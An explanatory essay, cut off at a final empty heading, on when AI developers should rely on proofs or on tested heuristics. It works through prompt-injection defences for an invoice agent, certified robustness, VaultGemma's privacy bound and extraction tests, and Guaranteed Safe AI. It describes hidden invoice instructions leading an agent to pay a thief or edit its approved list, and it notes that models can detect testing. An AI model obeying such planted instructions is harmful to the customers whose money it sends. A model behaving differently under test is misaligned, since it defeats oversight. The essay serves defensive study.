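# When AI developers should prefer certifiable methods over better-performing heuristics

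## The choice between a guarantee and a better test result

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems have two main grounds for calling a system, or a safeguard within it, safe. They can rely on a mathematical proof or on a record of good results in tests or in use. A proof shows that, under certain assumptions, a stated failure cannot happen or happens no more often than a stated rate. A safeguard with a proof tends to do less, because its designer had to restrict it to make the proof possible. One with a good record may do much more, but there is no assurance that the good results will continue. Developers face this choice in AI security, in the control of robots and vehicles, and in the safety arguments for their most capable models. Designers of bridges, boilers, reactors and aircraft faced it long before.

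Suppose a company sells an AI agent, a language model that can act through software tools, to handle its customers' email and invoices. A stranger can hide an instruction in an invoice, and the agent may follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The company can choose between two defences. The first is a fixed rule in the software around the model that allows payments only to recipients the customer has already approved. No wording in an invoice can get past the rule, because it checks only the recipient. But the agent then fails at ordinary requests such as "pay whoever sent this" when the sender hasn't been approved. The second defence is a classifier, a separate model that looks for hidden instructions and deletes them. With the classifier, the agent completes nearly every task and has resisted most of the attacks the company's testers have tried so far.

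The example is simplified, but developers do face this dilemma. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences against prompt injection and found that most either made the agent considerably less useful or left it insecure. In the simulations in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), guardrails that work on the model's prompt left 98–99% of ordinary tasks intact, but attackers with 25 tries always got through. These simulations assume that such guardrails weaken under repeated attempts.

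### The terms

The payment rule is a *certifiable method*, meaning that someone can prove a stated property of it, or bound that property with a stated probability, under stated assumptions. The *certificate* is the proof or bound, together with its assumptions. Here it would be an argument that no payment reaches an unapproved recipient, provided that every payment passes through the checking code and nobody has tampered with the list. The *specification* is the precise statement of the property that the certificate establishes, in this case "no payment goes to a recipient outside the approved list". The company wants something broader, that no customer loses money to a fraudster. If a thief takes over an approved supplier's account, the next payment to that account goes to the thief even though it satisfies the specification.

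The classifier is a *heuristic*, a method that people trust because it has worked well in tests or in use, without a proof that it will keep working. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is also a heuristic, and so are most of the filters that developers place around their models.

Engineers call a method *conservative* when it errs on the safe side by overestimating the risk or load. A bridge designer who assumes that loaded lorries fill every lane at once is being conservative. The designer may have no proof that this assumption is the worst case, so a conservative method need not be certifiable. A *safety margin* is an allowance for what is not known, expressed as a factor or a distance from a limit. If tests suggest that an agent becomes unreliable after 40 unsupervised steps, an operator might stop it at 20. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a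 system is safe enough for a stated use. The email company's safety case might cover payments to known suppliers, but it would not help a firm whose agent trades shares.

### Three strengths of evidence

The strongest kind of evidence is a proof that, for every input x in a set X, the system's output meets the specification. The assumptions determine which inputs belong to X, and the proof establishes nothing about inputs outside it. Computer scientists call constructing and checking such proofs formal verification. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, credits formal verification with real guarantees but notes that it scales badly to large systems and often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning. Such properties can rarely be written as formulas. For example, there is a formula for "the recipient is on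 the list" but not for "the invoice is honest".

A probabilistic bound is weaker. It has the form "for an input drawn at random from the distribution D, the probability of failure is at most p". It often comes with a confidence level, which allows for the chance that the sample used to derive the bound was unusually favorable. Because the bound applies to the average over D, a method that fails at most once in 1,000 uses may still fail every time on a particular rare input. This may be good enough for accidents, but the bound may be worthless against an attacker, who can find such an input and send it every time.

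The weakest of the three is a test result on a sample, reported as k failures in n trials. Taken alone, it describes only those n trials. If the testers drew them at random from the conditions of use, statistics can turn the result into a probabilistic bound, but testers of AI systems seldom draw their trials that way. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how much a result can depend on the set-up: one defence leaked secrets at a rate of 0.4% over 25 rounds of attack and 3.8% over 277. In the same experiments, a filter on the model's output let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. Although the filter is fixed code with no learned part, its impressive record is still a test result until somebody proves a property of the code.

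### Why "provable" and "safer" can come apart

This ranking orders statements by how much they establish, not methods by how safe they are. In an invented example, method A has a proof that it fails at most once in 1,000 uses in all the conditions in which the developer will use it. Method B has no proof, and it failed once in 100,000 tests. B looks a hundred times better. It still looks much better after allowing for sampling error, because the upper 95% confidence limit for one failure in 100,000 random trials is about one in 21,000.

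Suppose, however, that the testers drew only easy inputs, and that B fails on one hard input in ten. If 2% of real uses are hard, B's failure rate in use is roughly

0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.002,

or once in 500 uses, twice as often as A's proof allows. If only 0.1% of real uses are hard, the same sum gives about one failure in 9,000 uses, and B is far better than anything the proof promises for A. The two figures cross when about 1% of uses are hard. So the decision turns on the share of hard inputs, and neither A's proof nor B's tests measured it.

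A developer who picks B because one in 100,000 is lower than one in 1,000 is also comparing an estimate with an upper bound. A's figure is the upper bound, and its true failure rate might be one in a million if the proof technique is too coarse to establish it. B's figure is only an estimate, made under the wrong conditions.

Even a real certificate can stop holding when someone moves the method to a new setting where its assumptions fail. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection against agents, may provide an example. It tested adapted versions of two published designs, CaMeL and Progent, which limit what an agent may do instead of trying to recognise attacks. Across five models and 200 pairs of attack and task, neither design produced an attack success rate distinguishable from that with no defence. Progent also cut the agents' usefulness by 64–75% on three of the four models with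 usefulness data. A model specially trained to resist injection, which is a heuristic defence, did measurably better than its counterpart without that training.

*INFUSE* limits its finding to its own adaptations, so it does not show that such designs fail in general. In tests by Ma and colleagues on a small OpenAI model, five defences nearly stopped a fixed set of attacks, but only Progent remained effective against adaptive ones. The protection most likely depends on a particular policy applied to a particular set of tools, so another team probably cannot get it just by installing software of the same name.

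### Where frontier models stand

Nobody can yet certify that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, will behave well. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of AI companies and government safety institutes, prepared *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). It finds that current formal and quantitative techniques cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave, and that they are neither common nor practical for such systems. However, it lists AI-written code, scaffolding (the software that connects a model to its tools) and containment measures as things whose properties engineers can aim to prove.

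The same division applies in the invoice example. Nobody can prove that the language model will ignore a hidden instruction, but a programmer may well be able to prove that the payment code rejects every recipient who is not on the list, whatever the model outputs.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over 100 experts, gives reasons for the gap. Proofs about a model hold only if testing conditions match deployment conditions, researchers have not tried them against many types of adversary, and the techniques do not scale to large models. The experts disagree considerably about whether formal verification will ever be very useful here.

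A frontier developer can't just rely on a strong test record either. The Singapore document cites a competition in which attackers found over 60,000 successful exploits against the guardrails of 19 AI systems in commercial use. It also warns that models can now often detect when they are being tested, which makes the results less trustworthy. This is worse than the problem of easy test conditions in the invented example, because the model itself may behave differently in tests than in use. In practice, a developer usually weighs a certificate for part of the system against a patchy test record for the whole.

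Part of this trade-off may be permanent. In *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, Floridi (2025) proposes that no sufficiently expressive AI system can have both provable correctness and a broad domain. He defines a system's certainty C as one minus its error probability on its worst input. Its scope S is the complexity of its possible inputs plus that of its possible outputs, where complexity means the length of the shortest program that describes them. The conjecture is that C × S ≤ k for some universal constant k. A pocket calculator has high certainty and tiny scope, while a large language model has the reverse.

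Floridi leaves the conjecture open and suspects it is more an empirical regularity than a theorem. A very short program can describe the set of all possible texts, so the formula counts a language model's inputs as simple, when Floridi needs them to count as complex. The looser idea that guarantees require restrictions is better supported, because no general procedure can verify arbitrary programs, and verification succeeds in practice when engineers narrow the problem. A developer should therefore expect a certificate to restrict what the system may do, and should ask how much would be lost through that restriction.

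### What engineering codes can contribute

Engineering codes, the rules that designers of structures and machines must follow, are a useful record of how committees regulated methods whose failure rates nobody knew. The committees had to tell designers how strong to make a beam when loads were uncertain, collapses were too rare to count, and better statistics would have required more collapses. They fixed margins, allowed some methods of calculation and not others, and revised both after accidents and new experiments. Much of their reasoning survives in writing, with numbers. AI developers have little that compares, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that their published safety frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. The analogy is weakest where there is an attacker, who will look for a system's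 weak points, because loads such as snow don't depend on where a structure is weak.

### The order of the steps

A developer, or a reviewer of the developer's safety case, should first check what the certificate covers, because a proof of the wrong property is no reason to choose the certified method. If the property is the right one, the next step is to measure how many tasks are lost by using the certified method, and how much computing time and delay it adds. The heuristic's test record needs equally close scrutiny, including who attacked the heuristic and under what conditions. The developer should add a safety margin for what the tests leave unknown, and the history of structural codes is the best guide to choosing its size. The developer can then decide whether the evidence justifies an unproven or less conservative method, and record in advance which failures or findings would change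 the margin. Before giving up either method, the developer should check whether the stronger heuristic can run within a certified limit. The safety case should state the outcome as requirements that a reviewer can check, which the developer can use to decide when to insist on a certificate and when to accept the heuristic.

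## Checking what a certificate covers

A certificate is only as good as its assumptions, so a reviewer can start by separating two routes to harm. Let H be the harm that the developer wants to prevent, and let A be the event that every assumption behind the certificate is true in use. By the rules of probability,

P(H) = P(H | A) × P(A) + P(H | not A) × P(not A) ≤ P(H | A) + P(not A).

The chance of harm is therefore at most the chance of harm while the assumptions hold, plus the chance that they fail. A proof can bring the first term to zero, but it can't change the chance that the assumptions fail.

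Developers often don't write down the assumption that the specification rules out the harm. If H is "a customer loses money to a fraudster", the first term for the email company's payment rule is zero only if A also includes "no thief controls an approved supplier's account". Thieves do take over accounts, so P(not A) could easily be the largest number in the company's safety case.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies this equation to scientific reports about catastrophes, such as the safety reviews of particle colliders. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the report's argument is flawed, and one chance in 1,000 of catastrophe if it is. The reader's estimate should be just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the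 second term, which covers the case where the argument is flawed.

The upper bound is cruder than this estimate because it counts every failed assumption as a disaster, and it would give about one in 1,000. A developer who wants to use the smaller figure needs a reason to think the assumptions usually fail harmlessly, and such a reason is hard to find when an attacker chooses how they fail.

One in 1,000 is not a pessimistic figure for the chance of a hidden flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They also cite studies of hospital drug charts that imply dose errors in 1–2% of cases, although the staff knew that lives were at stake. They divide an argument into its theory, its model of the particular case and its calculations, each of which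 can be wrong. Checking a proof by computer nearly eliminates errors of calculation, but the three certificates below all depend on a model that can still be wrong.

### A certified radius for an image classifier

Tiny, well-chosen changes to a photograph can make an image classifier mislabel it, even though the photograph looks the same to a person. Randomized smoothing is a certifiable defence against such changes. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the strongest guarantee the method can give without further knowledge of the classifier.

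The method wraps around any existing classifier. To label an image, the developer makes many copies of it and adds random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The classifier labels each noisy copy, and the label with the most votes wins. Let pA be a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and pB an upper bound on the probability for the runner-up. The vote then stays the same for every change to the image smaller than

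r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The size of a change is its ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. Pixel values range from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness).

If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, then Φ⁻¹(pA) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is −2.326, so the radius is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. For scale, an attacker with a budget of 1.0 could change ten pixels by 80 out of 255 brightness steps each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

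The proof works because moving the image also moves the cloud of noisy copies around it, and the old and new clouds overlap. Cohen and colleagues consider all classifiers that give the winning label to at least a share pA of the old cloud. They show that the one giving it to the smallest share of the new cloud has a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction of the move. After a move of size d, this worst-case classifier still gives the label a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ) of the votes, where Φ converts standard deviations into a probability. With the numbers above, the label keeps at least 63% of the votes after a move of 1.0, so it doesn't change, but its share could fall to 47% after a move of 1.2, so it may change.

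Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the developer has to estimate it by sampling. Even if every noisy copy gets the same label, the developer needs 688 copies to establish with 99.9% confidence that pA is at least 0.99. The certificate is therefore probabilistic, and sampling may produce a false one in up to 1 in 1,000 cases.

### What the radius leaves out

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the radius is only a distance within which the label will not change, not the distance to the nearest successful attack, and that the label may be wrong to begin with. They imagine a classifier that ignores its input and gives every image the same label with probability 0.75. With σ = 0.5 and two classes, the formula gives a radius of 0.34 for every image.

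An image that an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate. Suppose he changes a photograph of a panda until the system labels nearly all its noisy copies "gibbon". The system then certifies "gibbon", and the certificate protects the wrong label against small corrections. This problem tends not to show in published results, because researchers know the true labels of their test images. When Cohen and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 37% at radius 1.0 on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, they count only images that the system labels correctly. A system in use can't make that check, because it doesn't have the true labels.

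The certificate on the altered panda rules out an attack smaller than its radius. If the radius is 1.16, every image within 1.16 of the altered one gets the label "gibbon". The original photograph got the label "panda", so the attacker must have changed it by at least 1.16. Cullen and colleagues accept that the label is stable against an attacker who stays within the radius. The weak point is the assumption that he stays within it, which belongs to the second term of the bound and which smoothing does nothing to enforce.

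An attacker can also leave the certified region with a change that looks trivial. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If he changes each by one brightness step out of 255, the ℓ2 size of the change is about 1.52, well outside a radius of 1.16. The model may still give the same label, but the certificate no longer guarantees it. Cullen and colleagues prove a general version of this mismatch between ways of measuring a change, and add that rotating or shifting an image is unlikely to fall within the usual certificates. They also warn that an attacker who can see the radii learns where not to search.

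Most of their remedies are open questions for researchers, such as how to test certificates on realistic data, how to cover several measures of change at once, and how to extend certificates beyond classifiers. They also give advice that organisations can use now, which is to show the radii only to people with trusted access to the model and to treat a radius as one signal among several when assessing risk. They also want openly audited code, modelled on OpenDP, a shared software library for privacy guarantees.

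Two years earlier, the certification researchers Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) had defended their field in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* They concede that few practitioners use certified defences and that the practical effect of the research is unclear. But they argue that a model in a security-critical role must at least resist small changes to its input. They also argue that a certificate ends the cycle in which each new defence lasts until somebody finds a better attack, and that a system can run the check on every input and decline to answer when it fails.

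Declining to answer fits even the critics' view, since Cullen and colleagues regard a missing certificate as the only reliable information the technique now gives a user. Declining does not solve the panda problem, however, because the altered panda passes the check. A developer can therefore use the radius to reject fragile inputs, but needs other evidence before trusting those that pass.

### VaultGemma and the repeated text

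Language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training data word for word, including private details. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model with a certified limit on such copying. Its developers trained it from the start with differential privacy, which bounds how much any one item of training data can affect the finished model.

Ordinary training repeatedly takes a batch of text, calculates how to adjust the model's parameters to predict that text better, and adjusts them. Private training also limits each sequence's contribution to the adjustment to a fixed maximum, and adds random noise to the total to hide what any one sequence contributed. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report in *VaultGemma* that they trained a model this way for 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 sequences in each batch.

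To state the guarantee, imagine training the model twice, once on all the data and once with a single sequence blanked out. For any set S of possible results,

P(result in S, full data) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S, one sequence blanked) + δ,

and the same holds with the two data sets exchanged. VaultGemma has ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Since e² is about 7.4, the presence of one sequence can make any outcome at most 7.4 times as likely, apart from a negligible addition. The unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, the word fragments that the model reads.

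Private training made the model considerably less capable. The team compared it with Gemma 3 1B, a non-private Google model of the same size, and with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019.

| Benchmark (score, %) | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E, easy science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a likely continuation | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA, social situations | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
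| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Some of the gap may come from other improvements in Gemma 3, because VaultGemma uses the data and the older recipe of Gemma 2.

To test for memorization, the team then drew about a million samples from the training data, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no memorization, either exact or with up to 10% of the tokens different. The earlier Gemma models were all trained without privacy, and every one showed some memorization.

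In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026) suspected that the sampling had missed the risky passages. Models seldom memorize text they have seen only once, and a uniform sample consists mostly of such text. Diwan and colleagues therefore took about 15,000 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a large public collection of text, and kept only those whose opening always has the same continuation there. VaultGemma reproduced 7.6% of the continuations exactly, compared with 10.9% for the non-private Gemma 2 2B and 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B, a non-private Meta model of VaultGemma's size. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's figure rose to 9.8%.

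These results do not contradict the guarantee, because Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues state that two copies of a sequence count as separate units. Each further copy multiplies the permitted factor by e², so repetition quickly weakens the protection. Suppose a model that had never seen a passage would produce it with a probability of one in a million. One copy in the training data can raise this to about seven in a million, and five copies to about 2%, since e¹⁰ is about 22,000. With seven copies, the factor passes a million and the guarantee no longer sets any limit. The team says its sampling could draw a single document up to seven times, and popular text also appears in many different documents.

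In Google's announcement, *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) stated plainly that the model essentially does not know a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally supply a fact that many sequences contain. A customer who read only "differentially private" and "no detectable memorization" could easily have missed this limitation. The memorization test didn't help reveal it, because the test concentrated on rare text that the certificate already protected.

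The 7.6% figure has limits too. Google has not published the training data, so Diwan and colleagues can't know how often each passage appeared in it, or whether every passage did. They also asked the model 200 times for contact details of people with common first names, and twice got details that matched a real person, but they say this is not calibrated evidence of memorization. They do show that private training reduced the copying of frequent text by only about 30%. For frequent text, VaultGemma is in effect a heuristic, and its privacy has to be judged by tests instead of the proof. Aerni and co-authors studied how such tests can make heuristic defences look stronger than they are.

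A person's phone number may appear on dozens of web pages, so a single sequence is the wrong unit for protecting that person. Sinha and McKenna recommend guarantees per user wherever a developer can tell which data belong to whom, but developers can seldom tell this for text collected from the web.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending certificates from labels and training data to a system's effects on the world. The methods it describes have three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs change its surroundings, including the modellers' uncertainty about those changes. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification within the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

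For a self-driving car, the world model would cover the car's other components, the road, the weather and the behaviour of other road users. The specification would be a ranked set of driving rules. While the car drives, a monitor would check whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and hand control to a simpler backup system if they do not.

The paper grades each part by how much safety it would provide. The grades for world models run from having no model, through simulators that nobody can inspect, to models verified against the laws of physics. The eleven levels for verifiers run from ad hoc tests to short proofs that a person can read. Only the top three verifier levels give the strong guarantees the authors want. These levels have either a known bound on what the check may have missed or a sound bound on the probability of failure.

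A footnote in the paper gives a bound on how much an imperfect world model can weaken the guarantee from a correct proof. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the proof covers n steps, the system meets its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in 10,000, this minimum probability is 90% after 1,000 steps but only 37% after 10,000, even though the first term of the risk bound is zero in both cases.

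Critics doubt that anyone can make ε small where it matters. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the dangers lie in the physical world. Engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance rover's 2021 Mars landing, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

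Dickson considers harm even harder to model than machinery. He argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus will hurt people would require simulating an entire human body over years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one minimal cell. To prove that a chatbot will never misinform anyone, a modeller would have to know who will read each answer and what they will do with it. Even a genuine photograph can mislead when somebody shows it out of context. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues that the three-part design only moves the problem, because the developer must now convince others that the world model is accurate. He would rather spend the time listing the threats and examining them directly.

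*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the paper's co-authors, mainly argues that a world model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model may correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature, and a proof can rely on that prediction. Similarly, to screen for dangerous viruses, it would be enough to check every protein of the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells and reject anything that might help the virus get in, without simulating a body. This conservative screen would also reject some useful gene therapies.

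This reply narrows the specification as well as the model. The screen would address infection by a virus, but Dickson also mentions someone using gene-editing tools to insert a harmful sequence directly into human cells, and a test for entry through the cell surface would miss that. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a more modest near-term goal, a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. This is similar to the email company's payment rule, but it uses a list of forbidden sequences instead of approved recipients. It also would not cover a danger missing from the list.

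One objection is that guarantees will last only for short periods. The co-author replies that short periods may be enough, since the verifier can check whether the backup system could still restore safety a few steps from now, and switch to the backup if it couldn't. Another reply is that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and in this one they are at least written down. That helps a reviewer, but writing an assumption down doesn't make it more likely to be true.

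Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI is capable enough to carry out complicated plans reliably, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But the model inside such an AI may be impossible for people to inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that, for human behaviour, there may be a trade-off between a model that people can understand and one that predicts well. They propose allowing for a range of possible behaviours instead of predicting one.

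The two sides agree on more than the titles suggest. The co-author recommends the approach for power grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists understand well, but does not consider it promising for safe chatbots. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software. They still disagree, mainly about how often a world model of something like a power grid would be wrong.

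The main attempt to put the proposal into practice has since moved towards software. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple led at first. The original plan was to show that AI could control physical systems under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the agency had stopped a competition to develop specialised AI for this workflow because commercial models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway.

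Ammann (2026), who took over as director, sets out a revised plan in *Safeguarded AI* that moves the £18 million set aside for that work to tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also judges an international consensus on gatekeepers less likely than before. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, there are eight new projects in cybersecurity, including work on containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices, and a planned second round on physical systems will not go ahead. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

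ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, so they do not show whether world models can work. They do move the programme into the area where its critics had the fewest objections, because a computer program's surroundings are much easier to describe than a city's traffic. Ammann also expects that as AI makes proofs easy to produce, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to examine.

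### Questions to put to a certificate

A reviewer can examine the specification and assumptions without following the proof. The payment rule shows what each question might turn up.

1. What harm could happen while the certified statement remains true? The agent could pay an approved supplier ten times for the same invoice without breaking the rule.

2. What is the unit of the guarantee, and what happens when units add up? The rule checks one payment at a time, so it puts no limit on the total that leaves the account in a day.

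3. What must an attacker be unable to do, and what stops him? If the agent can edit the approved list, a hidden instruction can tell it to add the thief first and pay him afterwards. The company needs a separate control on the list, and that control needs its own evidence.

4. Does the proof concern the system that is actually running? A programmer may later add a refund feature that sends money without passing through the checking code. Proofs about neural networks have a subtler version of this problem, which Hatfield-Dodds points out: some treat the computer's rounded numbers as exact, and their conclusions may not hold for the real calculation.

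5. Who would notice that an assumption had failed, and what would the system do then? The company could compare each day's payments with the approved list and freeze the account at the first mismatch. It would have to decide in advance who may unfreeze it.

6. How does the chance that the assumptions fail compare with the certified failure rate? If the certificate promises one failure in a billion payments and a thief controls an approved account for one payment in 100,000, a better proof would gain the company nothing. It should spend the money on confirming changes to suppliers' bank details by telephone.

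## Measuring what the certificate costs

A certificate that covers the right harm still reduces performance. The loss is easy to see with the email company's payment rule, because customers notice every request the agent can't complete. It is harder to see with a neural network, because the restriction limits what the network can learn during training. One example is *interval bound propagation* (IBP), which certifies image classifiers without random sampling.

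### How loose bounds hold a network back

IBP passes a whole range of inputs through the network at once. The developer lets every pixel value in an image move up or down by at most ε, so each value becomes an interval. The computer then works through the network layer by layer, finding the lowest and highest value each unit could take and keeping the worst case at every step. This gives a lower limit on how far the correct label's score exceeds each other label's score. If all these limits are above zero, no allowed change to the image can alter the predicted label.

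Interval arithmetic has a weakness: it ignores how quantities depend on one another. For example, x − x is always 0. But if x lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic treats the two x's as if they could vary separately, and calculates a range from −1 − 1 = −2 to 1 − (−1) = 2. This range is correct, since it contains 0, but it is far too wide.

The same thing happens in a network with two units. One computes max(0, x), the other max(0, −x), and the output is their sum. For x between −1 and 1, the output lies between 0 and 1. IBP bounds each unit separately between 0 and 1 and adds the bounds, which gives a range of 0 to 2 for the sum, although the two units can never both be 1.

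In general, a layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W and adds constants b. If the inputs have midpoints c and half-widths r, the results have midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. Without the signs, uncertainties never cancel. If each layer of a seven-layer network made the range twice as wide as it should be, the final range would be 128 times too wide.

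A developer who wants certificates therefore has to train the network so that even these loose bounds pass. Training adjusts a network to reduce its *loss*, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. For a network under attack, three losses matter:

loss on the attacks found ≤ loss on the worst allowed image ≤ loss calculated from the IBP bounds.

Nobody can compute the exact worst-case loss of a large network. *Adversarial training*, the most successful heuristic defence, attacks the network during training and reduces the loss under those attacks, which is a lower bound on the worst case. *Certified training* reduces a provable upper bound. A network can lower that upper bound by becoming more robust, but also by avoiding large weights and any calculation that relies on cancellation, even one that would help it classify inputs correctly. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in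 *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, attribute a significant drop in ordinary performance to the looseness of the upper bounds.

Newer methods compromise. MTL-IBP trains on a weighted average of the left and right losses, while SABR applies the interval calculation to a smaller range of images around an attack. Networks trained in these ways often fail the simple IBP check, so a slower verifier then checks them by splitting the problem into cases. In the two-unit network, it would treat x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 separately. One unit is always 0 in each case, so both cases give the exact range of 0 to 1. But 20 units that could each be on or off can require 2²⁰ cases, about a million, and real networks have thousands of units.

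### The measured gap on images

Researchers usually compare the two kinds of training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and often let the attacker change every pixel value by up to 8 of 255 brightness steps. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) reports an adversarially trained network that labelled about 94% of unaltered test images correctly, and about 74% under a standard set of strong attacks. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2024) reports that a network trained with MTL-IBP labelled about 53% of unaltered images correctly. For about 35% of the test images, the label was proven to be correct under every allowed change.

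The 35% is a lower bound that holds against every attack of the permitted size, while the 74% is an upper bound that a better attack could lower. The adversarially trained network was also far larger and learned from a great many additional synthetic images. The difference of 39 percentage points therefore overstates the accuracy lost to the proof alone. The loss also depends heavily on the size of the attack. When the attacker could change each value by only 2 steps, MTL-IBP labelled about 80% of unaltered images correctly and certified about 63%.

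Later work has not closed the gap at 8 steps. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) retuned four certified methods and found only marginal progress at this size since the first IBP training. Retuning often failed to beat published certified accuracy, but it did find networks with similar certified accuracy that did better on unaltered images.

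For a time, certified training looked worse than adversarial training even for robustness, which it was meant to improve. In 2022, *Certified defences hurt generalisation* reported that certified defences were less accurate, less robust and less fair than heuristic ones. A developer who chose a certified defence for its proof could therefore have ended up with a network that was easier to attack. That result no longer holds in every setting. De Palma and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10 with large permitted changes, pure IBP training beat a strong form of adversarial training under attack when the networks were shallower and the training longer.

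They also found that certified training can be useful even when no certificate is needed. Adversarial training with single-step attacks takes relatively little compute, but it can suddenly produce a network that resists those attacks and fails against nearly all multi-step attacks. Adding a suitably tuned IBP term to the training prevented this collapse. Other researchers have trained a certifiable network to imitate an adversarially trained "teacher" to recover some of the lost accuracy.

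### Why a single setting misleads

Every certified training method has settings that trade ordinary accuracy against certified accuracy, so one published pair of numbers is weak evidence of how good the method is. Suppose method A reaches 80% ordinary and 60% certified accuracy, and method B reaches 76% and 63%. Neither is clearly better. If retuning B gives 80% and 62%, then B has higher certified accuracy than A at the same ordinary accuracy, which nobody could have inferred from the first comparison.

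Kaulen and colleagues argue that researchers should compare whole trade-off curves instead. Each curve, called a *Pareto front*, contains the settings for which one accuracy can rise only if the other falls. To find it, they ran an automatic search over learning rates, training schedules, attack strengths and loss weights. The resulting curves beat nearly all the published results. CROWN-IBP, an older method, gained almost 6 percentage points of ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 2-step changes. Some of the field's apparent progress had come from comparing well-tuned new methods with badly tuned old ones.

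The curves also changed which method looked best. On CIFAR-10 with 2-step changes and on Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, SABR was generally best for developers who want high ordinary accuracy, and MTL-IBP gave the most certificates. With 8-step changes, all four methods, including plain IBP, had points on the combined curve.

The search tunes its settings on the same test images used for the final score, as is usual in this field. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images instead, as a developer preparing for real use must, every curve was worse. Published certified accuracies are therefore probably too high for new images. The proof for each test image remains valid, but the share of future images that will get a proof is a statistical estimate, and tuning on the test set biases it.

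Verifying the finished networks also took a lot of computing. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the slow verifier needed 1,311 hours for the MTL-IBP networks and 1,585 for the SABR networks on CIFAR-10 with 2-step changes. With a limit of 100 seconds, it needed 208 and 227 hours, and the curves stayed the same. A developer who is only choosing between methods can therefore stop the verifier early.

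The email company can draw its own curve by letting the agent pay unapproved recipients up to £20, £50 or £100 a day in total and recording how many ordinary requests succeed at each limit. The certificate would then guarantee a maximum daily loss to unapproved recipients instead of ruling it out. The company might find that a £50 limit allows most of the previously blocked requests to succeed, or that it hardly helps because nearly all the blocked invoices are for thousands of pounds.

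### The falling price of software proofs

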